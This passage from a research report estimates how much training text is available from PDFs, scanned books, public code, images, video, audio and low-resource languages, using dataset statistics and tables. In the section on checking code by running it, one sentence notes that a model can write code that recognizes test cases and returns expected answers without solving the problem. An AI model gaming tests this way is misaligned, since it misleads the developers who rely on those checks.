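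Cleaning then removed most of what the company had collected. Removing exact copies cut the English portion from 583 million files to 364 million, a spam filter cut it to 313 million, and removing near-copies cut it to 207 million. The finished dataset has 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025). Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, a selection of the most educational documents, keeps a little over 350 billion tokens. Long documents are not always carefully edited, and one of the largest sources in FinePDFs is a website with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

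The Allen Institute for AI later built another PDF collection for its OLMo 3 models without using Common Crawl, so Hugging Face's three trillion tokens do not include all the available PDF text.

### What scanning errors cost

Turning a picture of a page into text requires optical character recognition (OCR), which makes mistakes. Harvard's volumes average about 88 on both Google's quality score and a second tool that checks how much of the text looks like real language, but neither score measures the share of wrong letters. A classifier that Cargnelutti and colleagues trained marked 13 percent of lines as noise or broken text, but it agreed with its reference labels only 71 percent of the time. The researchers considered the words generally satisfactory and found more trouble with layout. Page numbers and running heads land in the middle of sentences, and tables turn into strings of loose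 words.

Poor text extraction appears to have little effect on a trained model. In one experiment, Hugging Face discarded the 64 percent of English PDFs with the worst text extraction, and the resulting models were nearly indistinguishable from models trained without the filter. This is encouraging for old books, but the evidence is indirect because fewer than a third of the PDFs needed OCR. Some scanned documents are also lost entirely. Extraction failed for 14 percent of the files that Hugging Face sent to OCR, compared with 1 percent of the rest.

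Anyone who has the page images can repeat the OCR with better software. The model Hugging Face used processes about five pages a second on one H100, a chip common in AI data centers, so a hundred chips could reprocess all 394 million of Harvard's pages in about nine days. However, newer OCR models can invent text. The one Hugging Face used made up fluent paragraphs on about 0.1 percent of pages, mostly blank ones or pictures.

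### Buying books to cut them up

Some developers buy printed copies of books that are still in copyright. Anthropic began a large buying program in early 2024, which an internal document described as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world" (Price 2026, *Washington Post*). The company spent tens of millions of dollars on potentially millions of books, according to Audible's notes for a podcast about the court filings, *The quest to ‘destructively scan’ all the world’s books*. A hydraulic machine cuts off the spines, high-speed scanners copy the loose pages, and a recycling company takes the paper away, according to Literary Hub. A US judge ruled in 2025 that training on purchased books was lawful.

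Scanning capacity limits how much text scanned books can add. Datamation, a firm that scanned books for Anthropic, said it could scan 500,000 to 2 million books in six months, according to court documents cited in The Korea Daily's *Anthropic Used Books* (2026). Two million books as long as the average Harvard volume would hold about half a trillion tokens. At that top speed, one firm would need about 40 years to scan 165 million books.

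In July 2026, news organizations began to report unexplained bulk orders for used books. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, describes an email in which a company called 2077AI asked an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, for delivery to China. The company gave no reason for the order and did not answer questions. Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports similar orders from buyers with names such as "Red Sparrow Project". These customers bought dozens or hundreds of books at a time without haggling, on unrelated subjects such as oxygen treatment in Italy and marriage lawsuits in medieval England.

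Most of these buyers remain unidentified, but reporters for 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* traced one order by hiding a tracking device in a book. They followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut up and scanned books all day. The Korea Daily found shipping records for two loads of used books sent from Europe to Datamation in February and April. Together they weighed 26 tons, which is roughly 66,000 books, or at most 16 billion tokens. Anthropic says it buys books through ordinary commercial channels and does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones.

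Other suspicions have weaker support. 404 Media reported in *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* that the book database ISBNdb was offering to supply AI companies with printed books, and was advertising that old books contain no AI text. ISBNdb then took down the page with the offer and posted a statement on its website, which 404 Media quoted, saying that the page was a test of market interest and that the company had never bought, scanned or sold a book. Zoom Books, a Canadian company that some reports linked to the orders, said its purchases were part of its normal trade.

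Some booksellers think the buyers are working through the list of all ISBNs. FlowingData notes that the very large orders one seller received never included rare books without an ISBN. If the booksellers are right, the buying complements the open collections well, since ISBNs date from around 1970 and most public-domain books are much older. The orders were still arriving in December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

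### Compared with the filtered web

| Body of text | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Indexed web after filtering | 50 to 200 |
| All books, counting every edition | 16 to 41 |
| Books that Google had scanned by 2019 | 4 to 10 |
| HathiTrust's public-domain volumes | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Articles, theses, patents and court decisions | 1.5 to 5 |
| FinePDFs | 3 |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 0.24 |

A developer who could obtain every book and document in the table would have roughly 30 trillion tokens, compared with about 100 trillion from the filtered web. This estimate is generous because it includes reprints and assumes that all the text is good enough to keep. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, 30 percent more text would supply a training run with about 1.7 times as much compute. FinePDFs and Institutional Books, which researchers can already download, add only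 a little over 3 trillion tokens, and the web estimate probably includes some of those PDFs.

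## Public source code

Source code, the text of computer programs, is another large stock of human writing. Unlike most books, it has always been digital. Programmers publish much of it on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. AI developers train models on it mainly to teach them to program, but it could also replace ordinary text if that runs short.

### What counts as code

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which holds the current files and a record of earlier versions. Programmers save their changes in batches called commits. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the main version. Many repositories also have issues (bug reports and requests), documentation, and notebooks, which combine short pieces of code with explanations and results.

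Most of the training text comes from the current files in repositories. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe a training set with 775 billion tokens from code files, but only 33 billion from notebooks, 31 billion from issues and pull requests, and 1.6 billion from documentation. Strict selection explains part of the gap, since they used only 3.3 million of the about 300 million pull requests they found.

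Earlier versions are harder to count. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive, copies code with its full history from more than 5,000 platforms, according to slides by its co-founder Di Cosmo (2026). It holds over 27 billion unique files from over 420 million projects, or about 2,000 terabytes when compressed, according to slides by the other co-founder, Zacchiroli (2026). The archive stores identical copies only once, but a version that differs by a single character counts as another unique file. A file edited a hundred times may therefore count a hundred times, although nearly all of its text is the same.

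The best count of current files comes from Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which is based on a crawl of GitHub that finished in August 2025. It lists 43.9 billion files in 224 million public repositories. It omits the contents of 28.3 billion of those files because they were images, other binary files, very large files, or text in no recognizable programming language.

Most work on GitHub happens in private repositories. In 2025, 63 percent of repositories were public, according to the developer site FAUN.dev, but 4.97 billion of the year's 6.09 billion contributions went to private ones. GitHub's total activity is therefore a poor guide to how much code outsiders can read.

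### From terabytes to tokens

The Stack is a series of open code datasets. BigCode, a research project led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built the first two versions, and Hugging Face built the third. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still called version 2 the industry standard in November 2025. Version 3, released in 2026, is the largest open code dataset.

| Version | Date of the code | Full collection (TB) | Without near-copies (TB) | Training set (TB) | Training set (trillion tokens) |
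|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 2022 | 6.4 | 2.9 | not given | 0.2 |
| The Stack v2 | 2023 | 67.5 | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
| The Stack v3 | 2025 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 15.9 | 4.9 |

These sizes come from Hugging Face, which lists version 2 at about 550 billion tokens. Lozhkov and colleagues counted 775 billion across 619 languages. They also selected 17 languages totaling 525 billion tokens, and Hugging Face's lower figure may describe a similar selection.

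The full collections in the table already exclude code that the builders rejected because of its license. For the first release of version 1, BigCode started with 92 terabytes and kept 28 after choosing file types, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*. Keeping only code with a permissive license, which allows reuse with few conditions, reduced the 28 terabytes to 3. Removing near-copies left 1.5.

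For version 2, Lozhkov and colleagues also accepted files with no license. They still rejected commercial licenses and copyleft ones, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They describe the volume of copyleft code as relatively low, so most of what version 1 lost at this step probably had no license. Using unlicensed files is legally riskier because their authors have granted no public right to reuse the code. *Common Corpus* includes only permissively licensed code from the first two versions, which came to 283 billion tokens.

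Near-copies are common because programmers copy whole libraries into their own projects. To find them, Lozhkov and colleagues cut each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and computed a short fingerprint from the runs. Files with similar fingerprints probably share most of their runs. The team grouped files with an estimated overlap of at least 70 percent and kept one from each group, preferring files from repositories with more stars (GitHub's bookmarks). This step shrank version 2 by 52 percent but version 3 by only 13 percent. The newsletter article *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug removed more files from version 2 than intended. The version 3 crawl also skipped most forks, which are copies of a repository under another account.

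Filtering and sampling then cut version 2 from 32.1 terabytes to 2.0, a loss of 94 percent and proportionally the largest of any step. Many files in repositories are tables of data or the output of programs. The filters reject files labeled near the top as generated by software, files with extremely long lines, and files in which less than a quarter of the characters are letters. They also reject web pages in which visible text makes up less than a fifth of the code. HTML, the language of web pages, fell from 2,420 gigabytes to 99, while Python, which people mostly write by hand, fell only from 233 to 192. Lozhkov and colleagues also capped some formats to keep them from dominating, so not everything they left out was bad. Malware scans hardly affected the total, and neither did programmers' requests to remove their code, which took out 22,066 files.

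Version 3's training set is eight times the size of version 2's in bytes, but the full collection is only 1.7 times as large. If Hugging Face had kept 3 percent of the collection, as it did for version 2, the new training set would hold 3.4 terabytes instead of 15.9. Most of the increase therefore comes from keeping more of the code, and only a small part comes from code written in the two years between the crawls.

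How many of the 4.9 trillion tokens are worth using depends on the developer's standards. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used only repositories with at least ten stars, which yielded 187 billion tokens. A filtered, permissively licensed dataset from Nvidia added 220 billion, for a total of about 0.4 trillion tokens of carefully selected code, a twelfth of version 3. The full 113.7 terabytes would come to about 35 trillion tokens at version 3's ratio of 3.2 bytes per token, but much of that is data, markup and repetition. Five trillion tokens is a reasonable estimate of the usable stock of public code, compared with 50 to 200 trillion for the filtered web.

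### A few languages have most of the code

| Language | Version 2 without near-copies (GB) | Version 2 training set (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 354 | 211 |
| JavaScript | 1,115 | 200 |
| Java | 548 | 200 |
| Python | 233 | 192 |
| Rust | 15.6 | 12.4 |
| Haskell | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Fortran | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Julia | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Seven languages (the first four above plus PHP, C# and C) make up two-thirds of the training text in the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues list. The share would be higher if they had not capped Java and JavaScript at 200 gigabytes each. Julia, a language for scientific computing, has about 0.7 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as much text as Python.

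Hundreds of languages have even less. Pharo is a small language with an active community, but *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found only 748 Pharo repositories under the MIT license, a common permissive license. Of these, 415 loaded in a recent version of Pharo and used a suitable file format.

More Python code only partly solves a shortage of code in rarer languages such as Pharo or Julia. Translating code from common languages can help. One of the smaller datasets that Lozhkov and colleagues used has over 200,000 examples in Lua, Racket and OCaml, made by automatically translating Python functions and testing the results. Lozhkov and colleagues also paired about four million programs in eleven languages with their compiled form. Because different languages compile to the same low-level instructions, a model might use these pairs to connect a rare language with a common one.

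### Replacing missing text with code

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether code can make up for a shortage of ordinary text. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. In some runs all the tokens were web text, and in others they replaced part of the text with Python code from The Stack. They tested every model on 19 natural-language tasks, none of which involved writing programs.

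Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the training text with code did not lower the average score, but beyond half the score fell quickly. On two tasks, scores jumped as soon as the mixture contained any code. One of these tasks required tracking where people and objects ended up in a short story. The researchers suggest that code teaches models to keep track of things that change over a long passage, as a programmer does with variables. They concluded that adding code can double the useful training data.

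Later studies support part of this. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that including code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 percent and world knowledge by up to 4.2 percent, relative to training on text alone. Yingwei Ma and colleagues (2024) also found that code improved reasoning, with almost no harm to other tasks. Jackson Petty and colleagues (2024) found that more code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, but could worsen performance on grammar and on facts about the world.

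Code therefore seems to substitute well for text in teaching reasoning but less well in teaching facts, which makes sense because programs contain little about history or medicine. An average over 19 tasks can hide this trade-off. All these models were also small by current standards, and a larger model may have more capacity to learn from both code and text.

The bigger problem is that there isn't enough code. A text dataset of 42 billion tokens can be doubled with the same amount of code, but doubling the filtered web would take roughly 100 trillion tokens, twenty times the usable stock. A developer who wanted code to make up half of a training run as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would have to go through version 3 more than three times. Using all of version 3 once would add about 5 percent to the filtered web, enough data for a run with about 10 percent more compute.

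### How AI changes the supply

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, now write a large share of new code. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), reported record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits). Agents drafted 17 percent of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) also gives 40 percent.

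The human contribution seems to be shrinking as a share but not in absolute terms. EconoTimes reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that the number not drafted by agents rose from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Those other pull requests still include some AI-written code, because many programmers accept suggestions from an AI assistant as they type. A pull request can also change one line or ten thousand, so the agents' share of new code may be much higher or lower than their 40 percent share of pull requests.

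The volume of new code is uncertain for similar reasons. The full collection grew by 46 terabytes between versions 2 and 3, or about 24 terabytes a year. If 14 percent of that is usable, as in version 3, public code grew by about one trillion tokens a year before the latest surge. This estimate is rough because the two versions come from different kinds of crawl. GitHub's commits have since increased sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. If public code grew at the same rate, one year would add more than all of version 3. But agents may just be committing smaller pieces more often, and much of their work is in private repositories.

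Even version 3 contains AI writing. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub must include a substantial amount of it. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, already had 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024. As with web pages, older snapshots contain less AI writing but are out of date; they lack recent programming tools and language features. Some repositories record which AI assistant the programmers used, which would let researchers compare human and AI code as training data.

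### Checking code by running it

AI-written code has an advantage over AI-written prose because a computer can check some of it without human help. For example, if a model writes a function to sort a list of numbers, a test program can run it on several lists and compare the results with the correct order. If the function fails, the developer discards it or has the model try again. The test result does not depend on the model's judgment, so training on functions that pass can teach a model something it did not reliably know.

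Developers already use this kind of feedback. For the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a Gulf university's AI institute used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the results, and training favors the attempts that succeeded. The institute also used models to generate about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and released 3.28 terabytes of material on code reasoning and programming tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that synthetic code can complement real code, particularly in smaller mixture-of-experts models. Records of agents' coding sessions are another source, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a substantial increase in such data.

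Tests only catch the errors they were written to detect. A sorting function may pass every test and still be slow or fail on an empty list. A model can also write code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. Much public code is hard to run because it depends on software that the repository does not include. Lozhkov and colleagues avoided this problem by compiling their four million programs from self-contained solutions to programming exercises.

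Testing model-written code does not prevent model collapse, because tests cannot restore kinds of programs that the model never writes. Testing is most useful for adding correct solutions to well-defined problems. New kinds of software and changing requirements still have to come from outside the model.

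## Images, video and audio

Cameras produce data much faster than writers do, and current models can train on images, video and audio alongside text. Whether this data could make up for a shortage of text depends on how much of it exists, measured in units comparable with text, and on whether training on it makes a model better at language.

### How many tokens a picture is worth

The number of tokens a photograph becomes depends on how finely the encoder, the part of a model that reads images, divides its grid of colored dots. Text already consists of separate symbols. Epoch AI's 2024 article *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives several examples for images. The model Chameleon turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, while OpenAI charged customers for 255 tokens for an image of that size sent to GPT-4o. A newer encoder by Yu and colleagues needs only 32 tokens for an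 image of 256 by 256 pixels. More tokens can keep more detail, such as the small print on a sign, so the right number depends on what the model has to do with the image.

These tokens also hold different amounts of information. A typical text tokenizer picks each token from a vocabulary of about 2¹⁶ entries, so one token carries up to 16 bits. The encoder by Yu and colleagues picks from 2¹¹ entries, or 11 bits, so its 32 tokens are equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. Epoch AI used 22 as its central estimate and considered anything from 2 to 290 possible.

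Villalobos and colleagues had earlier estimated that an image is worth 30 text tokens. Their lower limit of three tokens comes from a 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues, which estimated how much information a tiny image shares with text. Their upper limit is the few hundred tokens that encoders often use per image, which probably include a lot of redundancy. They took the geometric mean, √(3 × 300) = 30, which is a reasonable midpoint for limits a hundredfold apart. The true number could still be ten times higher or lower, and the totals for images and video would change in proportion.

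### Photographs

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that people had been taking photographs at the current rate for ten years. Their appendix puts that rate at a couple of trillion a year, which would make 600 trillion tokens, but their published total is 300 trillion. The lower total is probably the intended one, since they also mention 100 pictures per person per year, or about 0.8 trillion worldwide, and Epoch AI's article, citing the same source, gives about one trillion.

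A bigger problem is that the estimate counts photographs taken, and many of these never leave the owner's phone or private backup. The public stock is therefore smaller than 300 trillion tokens, perhaps much smaller. Open collections are far smaller. LAION-5B, a well-known one from 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned images, less than a thousandth of the ten trillion photographs behind the estimate.

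### An error in the video estimate

For video, Villalobos and colleagues started from YouTube's statement that users upload 500 hours every minute. They treated each second as one independent image worth 30 tokens, and again assumed ten years at the same rate:

500 hours × 525,600 minutes × 3,600 seconds ≈ 0.95 trillion seconds a year

0.95 trillion × 10 years × 30 tokens ≈ 284 trillion tokens

The paper's figure for YouTube is 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues then divided by 7 percent, YouTube's share of internet traffic, to estimate a total of 1,350 trillion for all online video. Seven percent of that total is 94.5 trillion, which is what YouTube would hold at 10 tokens per second. They may have calculated the total at 10 tokens per second and later changed the text to 30. At 30, the total triples to about 4,050 trillion tokens.

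This would undermine their conclusion that video is too small a stock to matter much, since 4,050 trillion tokens is eight times their estimate for text on the indexed web. But the division by 7 percent is even less reliable than the token count. In a later article, Epoch AI uses the same 7 percent to argue the opposite, that YouTube is already so large that the whole internet probably does not hold much more video.

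Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every TikTok post from sample periods and estimated that users made 117 million posts in one day. At about 20 seconds each, that is 650,000 hours of video, compared with 720,000 hours a day on YouTube. By this rough check, YouTube could hold as little as 7 percent of the world's video only if more than a dozen other platforms were as big as TikTok. Traffic is a poor guide to how much a site stores, because it mostly reflects what people watch and download. A total of two or three times YouTube's stock seems more plausible than fourteen times.

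### Measuring YouTube by guessing addresses

The size of YouTube's stock is now much better known because researchers have found a way to sample its videos at random. Each video has one of 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) possible identifiers. If one in 1.2 billion randomly chosen identifiers leads to a video, the site must have about 15 billion videos.

Zuckerman and McGrady's first sample of about 10,000 videos took months on a university computing cluster (*The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, 2026). *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that takes hours. YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization and separately indexes the part of a video's identifier before a hyphen, so one search covers a great many identifiers. The shortcut finds only videos with a hyphen in the identifier, but its results were similar to those of the slower method.

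Zuckerman and McGrady estimated that YouTube had 15 billion public videos in mid-2024, averaging 558 seconds in length. When YouTube announced in 2025 that it had passed 20 billion uploads, the team repeated the estimate and got 19.4 billion. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026).

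| Estimate for YouTube | Videos (billion) | Length (trillion seconds) | Tokens at 30 a second (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours a minute for ten years | not given | 9.5 | 284 |
| Random sample, mid-2024 | 15 | 8.4 | 251 |
| Random sample, 2025 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 325 |
| Omdia, end of 2025 | 29 | 8.8 | 265 |

The 2025 row uses the average video length from 2024, which may be too high now that users upload so many Shorts (brief vertical videos). Omdia's figures imply an average of only about five minutes. The video counts differ by almost a factor of two, but the total lengths agree well and support the figure of 284 trillion rather than the printed 100 trillion.

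Thirty tokens per second is a high estimate, though, because one second of film looks much like the next. Epoch AI notes that a high-resolution photograph takes up about two megabytes, while an hour of high-definition video takes up about one gigabyte, or 0.3 megabytes per second. By that measure, a second of video holds about a seventh as much information as a photograph, and the estimate of YouTube's stock falls to around 40 trillion tokens. Developers also make use of this redundancy. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averages each group of four frames to fit four times as much video into the same number of tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

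Much of the footage is also ordinary. Zuckerman and McGrady's random videos included condo board meetings, used-car advertisements, church services and a lot of video gaming, and the median video had 41 views. Videos with few views can still be useful for training, and footage of daily life may be what a model lacks. No one has run experiments on video comparable to the filtering experiments on web text, so the usable share is unknown.

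Outside developers also have trouble accessing the stock. YouTube publishes no list of its channels. *TubeCensus* (Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco, 2026) assembled one from old pages in the Internet Archive, but its 106 million channels account for only about a third of YouTube's videos. Zheng and colleagues found that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies scraping it for AI training. Google, which owns YouTube, has no such difficulty, and an Omdia analyst called the site the backbone of the video data for the Gemini models.

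Unlike text, video would be easy to produce in bulk. Manufacturers made seven billion camera sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all of them recorded continuously, they would capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video in a year, about 20,000 times the amount on YouTube. Little would happen in most of this footage, which would show scenes such as empty rooms and parked cars.

### Speech and other audio

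Sound has the same conversion problem as pictures, but software can avoid it for speech by transcribing the words. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or two to three tokens a second. Good audio encoders need up to 1,500 bits to store each second of the sound itself, equivalent to about 94 text tokens, and most of those bits describe the voice, the room and the background noise.

Epoch AI estimates that the internet has 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of public audio, not counting audio that simply accompanies a video. Encoded directly as audio, this would be 50 to 100 trillion tokens. If all of it were speech, the transcripts would be only 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

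Podcasts are the largest part of the audio stock. One index lists 143 million episodes averaging about 40 minutes, which is 340 billion seconds and roughly one trillion tokens of transcript. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 2.7 billion tokens for one year of podcasts, but this is an arithmetic error, since its inputs of 30 million podcasts, 10 minutes each and 3 tokens a second multiply to 54 billion. Spotify's 100 million songs add 24 billion seconds but contain few words.

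YouTube has much more speech than that. If someone talked throughout every video, the transcripts would come to 25 to 32 trillion tokens. The share of time with speech is unknown, but if it is a third, YouTube holds around 10 trillion tokens of speech, about a tenth as much as the filtered web. More than half of the videos have no captions, so much of this speech is not yet in written form. Transcription software is less accurate with background music, poor sound and people talking over each other, but it is improving. Zuckerman and McGrady cite a news report that OpenAI built its transcription model, Whisper, to turn YouTube videos into training data, so some models have probably already learned from part of this stock.

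Some transcripts would duplicate existing text. An audiobook repeats a printed book, lyrics are often already online, and a newsreader usually works from a script that may resemble a published article. Conversation is less likely to duplicate existing text, and Epoch AI describes podcasts as mostly untranscribed. Many podcasts are also on YouTube, so the totals for podcasts and YouTube overlap. No one has measured how much of this speech would be new to a model trained on the web. Open speech collections are still small. Nvidia's Granary, released in 2025, has about a million hours of speech, or 11 billion tokens at three tokens per second.

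### Effects on a model's text ability

A model can learn from transcripts as it does from any other text. Pictures are a harder case because the exchange rate of 30 tokens measures information, and a photograph of a beach can contain plenty of information without teaching a model any grammar or history.

In 2023, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on equal parts text and one other kind of data and, according to Villalobos and colleagues, found some synergy between the two. Epoch AI cited evidence that training on speech and text together can beat training on either alone, and that the benefit may grow with scale. But it considered the research too scarce to conclude that images or video would help with language.

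More careful comparisons appeared in 2026. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* compared models that were each trained on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, which combines text with other media. Across six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters, adding multimodal data hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks. But the models trained with it did clearly better on questions about spatial relations, even though the questions contained no images.

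If multimodal tokens were as good as text, the largest addition would have had the same effect as 30 percent more text. That gain might be too small to affect benchmark scores, but it should show up in the loss. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models trained on images with matched models trained without the visual content, and the scaling law for text was nearly the same for both. The models trained on images scored slightly higher in coding, general understanding and common sense, but the average over 15 text benchmarks stayed level. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that visual data had very little effect on text performance.

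On this evidence, an image is worth close to zero text tokens for most language skills, so adding 300 trillion tokens of images to the text stock would be a mistake. However, the comparisons used small models and measured what images add to a given amount of text. A developer who has run out of new text would choose between training on images and repeating the same text, and images might do better in that comparison.

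Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented large example. Moonshot took a nearly finished text model, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and continued pretraining it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. Beforehand, Moonshot tested three ways of adding the same amount of visual data to a training run.

| When visual data starts | Visual share from then on | Visual knowledge | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
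|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 25.8 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 25.0 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of the run | 50% | 24.2 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding a small share of visual data early gave the best results on nearly every measure, including text. The table, however, has no row for a text-only model, so it shows when to add pictures but not whether they improve a model's language. At a 10 percent share, only 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens would be visual, so the model still learned mostly from text.

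*Kimi K2.5* also reports that visual training at a later stage directly improved the model's performance on text. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks such as counting objects and reading charts, its score rose from 84.7 to 86.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and from 84.3 to 86.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Moonshot suggests that the model became better calibrated on questions that require extracting structured information. It did not report a matching run with text tasks, so extra training of any kind might have had a similar effect. This stage also requires problems with checkable answers, which unlabeled video does not provide.

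### Video as a source of physical knowledge

Some researchers value video because it constantly shows things people rarely write down, such as how a cup falls when pushed off a table or how a shirt folds when someone lifts it by the sleeve. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that machines cannot learn how the physical world behaves from text alone. On this view, converting video into text tokens does not capture its value, because models learn different things from video than from text.

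The recent experiments fit this view fairly well. Training on images improved spatial reasoning but left most other text skills unchanged, and *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that varied multimodal pretraining helped with world modeling (predicting how a scene will change). These skills matter for robots and for assistants that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Epoch AI expects developers to scale up audiovisual training for uses like these, whether or not it improves their models' writing.

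Text remains important even when models also train on images, because text generally helps models with images more than images help them with text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that raising the share of language data from zero to 80 percent steadily improved every measure of visual understanding and made generated images match their descriptions better. Learning to generate images did not improve the models' other abilities. A shortage of text could therefore also hold back models built mainly for visual tasks.

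## Languages with little written text online

The web totals given so far combine all languages, and English has by far the largest share. A developer who wants a model to work well in Czech, Basque or Northern Sotho has much less text to use. For most languages, even a modest training run would already need more text than the web holds in that language.

### How much of the web is in English

Surveys put the English share of the web between 20 and 50 percent. English made up about 45 percent of Common Crawl when Villalobos and colleagues wrote, and 40.6 percent of the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* gives English 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. *Main Project 2*, from OBDILCI, a nonprofit observatory of online languages, puts English at 20.1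 percent of pages on the million most visited sites.

W3Techs and OBDILCI sample the same list of sites, and much of the gap between their figures probably comes from how they count multilingual sites. OBDILCI suspects that W3Techs counts each site under a single language, English whenever the site offers it. OBDILCI counts every version. In its June 2026 sample, 67.5 percent of sites had an English version, but the average site had 3.4 versions, so English made up about a fifth of all versions (0.675/3.4). This method gives every version equal weight, although many companies translate only part of a site. OBDILCI's program also failed to process 47 percent of the sites.

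Common Crawl counts pages, so the way sites are counted cannot explain its high share of English. Its crawler's preference for English pages may explain part of it. OBDILCI's *Main Project* also cites a count of 12 billion pages by the web-filtering company Netsweeper, which found that 26.3 percent were in English but has not explained how it chose the pages. The true share of English is probably well below half, though 20 percent may be too low.

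If English makes up a smaller share of the web than estimated, the web is larger but contains no more English text. At a 45 percent share, about 230 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are in English. If the true share is 20 percent, the largest correction that Villalobos and colleagues allow for, the web has 1,150 trillion tokens, and the additional 640 trillion are all in other languages. Much of that text would repeat existing pages, as when a hotel website describes the same rooms in seven languages, but the translations could still teach a model the other languages.

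A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has online. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the world's speakers with its share of Common Crawl pages. German has 1.6 percent of speakers and 5.7 percent of pages, while Arabic has 4.1 percent of speakers and 0.7 percent of pages, so German has about 20 times as many pages per speaker. English makes up 42.1 percent of pages in this comparison and 57.4 percent of the data on Hugging Face's dataset site, so the imbalance grows when people turn web pages into datasets.

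### How long the text would last

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project's dataset of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, a little over half of it in English. A compute-optimal model with 8 billion parameters needs 160 billion tokens. If training takes ten days, the text in each language would last as follows.

| Language | Tokens (billion) | Largest compute-optimal model from one epoch (parameters) | Time until the text runs out | Epochs needed |
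|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 658 | 33 billion | does not run out | 0.24 |
| Czech | 126 | 6.3 billion | 7.9 days | 1.3 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 160 million | 4.8 hours | 50 |
| Māori | 0.17 | 9 million | 16 minutes | 920 |
| Northern Sotho | 0.011 | 0.5 million | 1 minute | 15,000 |

The last two rows come from the dataset's previous edition. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) counts 87 million words of Māori and 5.3 million of Northern Sotho, a South African language with millions of speakers. The table assumes two tokens per word because tokenizers tend to split words in small languages into more pieces than English words. The newer edition may have more text in both languages, as it does in Basque, which grew from 2.0 to 3.2 billion tokens. A similar percentage increase would hardly change the result for Northern Sotho.

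The counts also vary between datasets. Hugging Face's FineWeb2, another large multilingual collection, has 329 billion tokens of Spanish, half as many as HPLT 3.0. It covers 1,811 languages, but the amount of text per language falls quickly down the ranking. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 589 billion words for Russian, its largest language, and 51 billion for Vietnamese, its twelfth largest.

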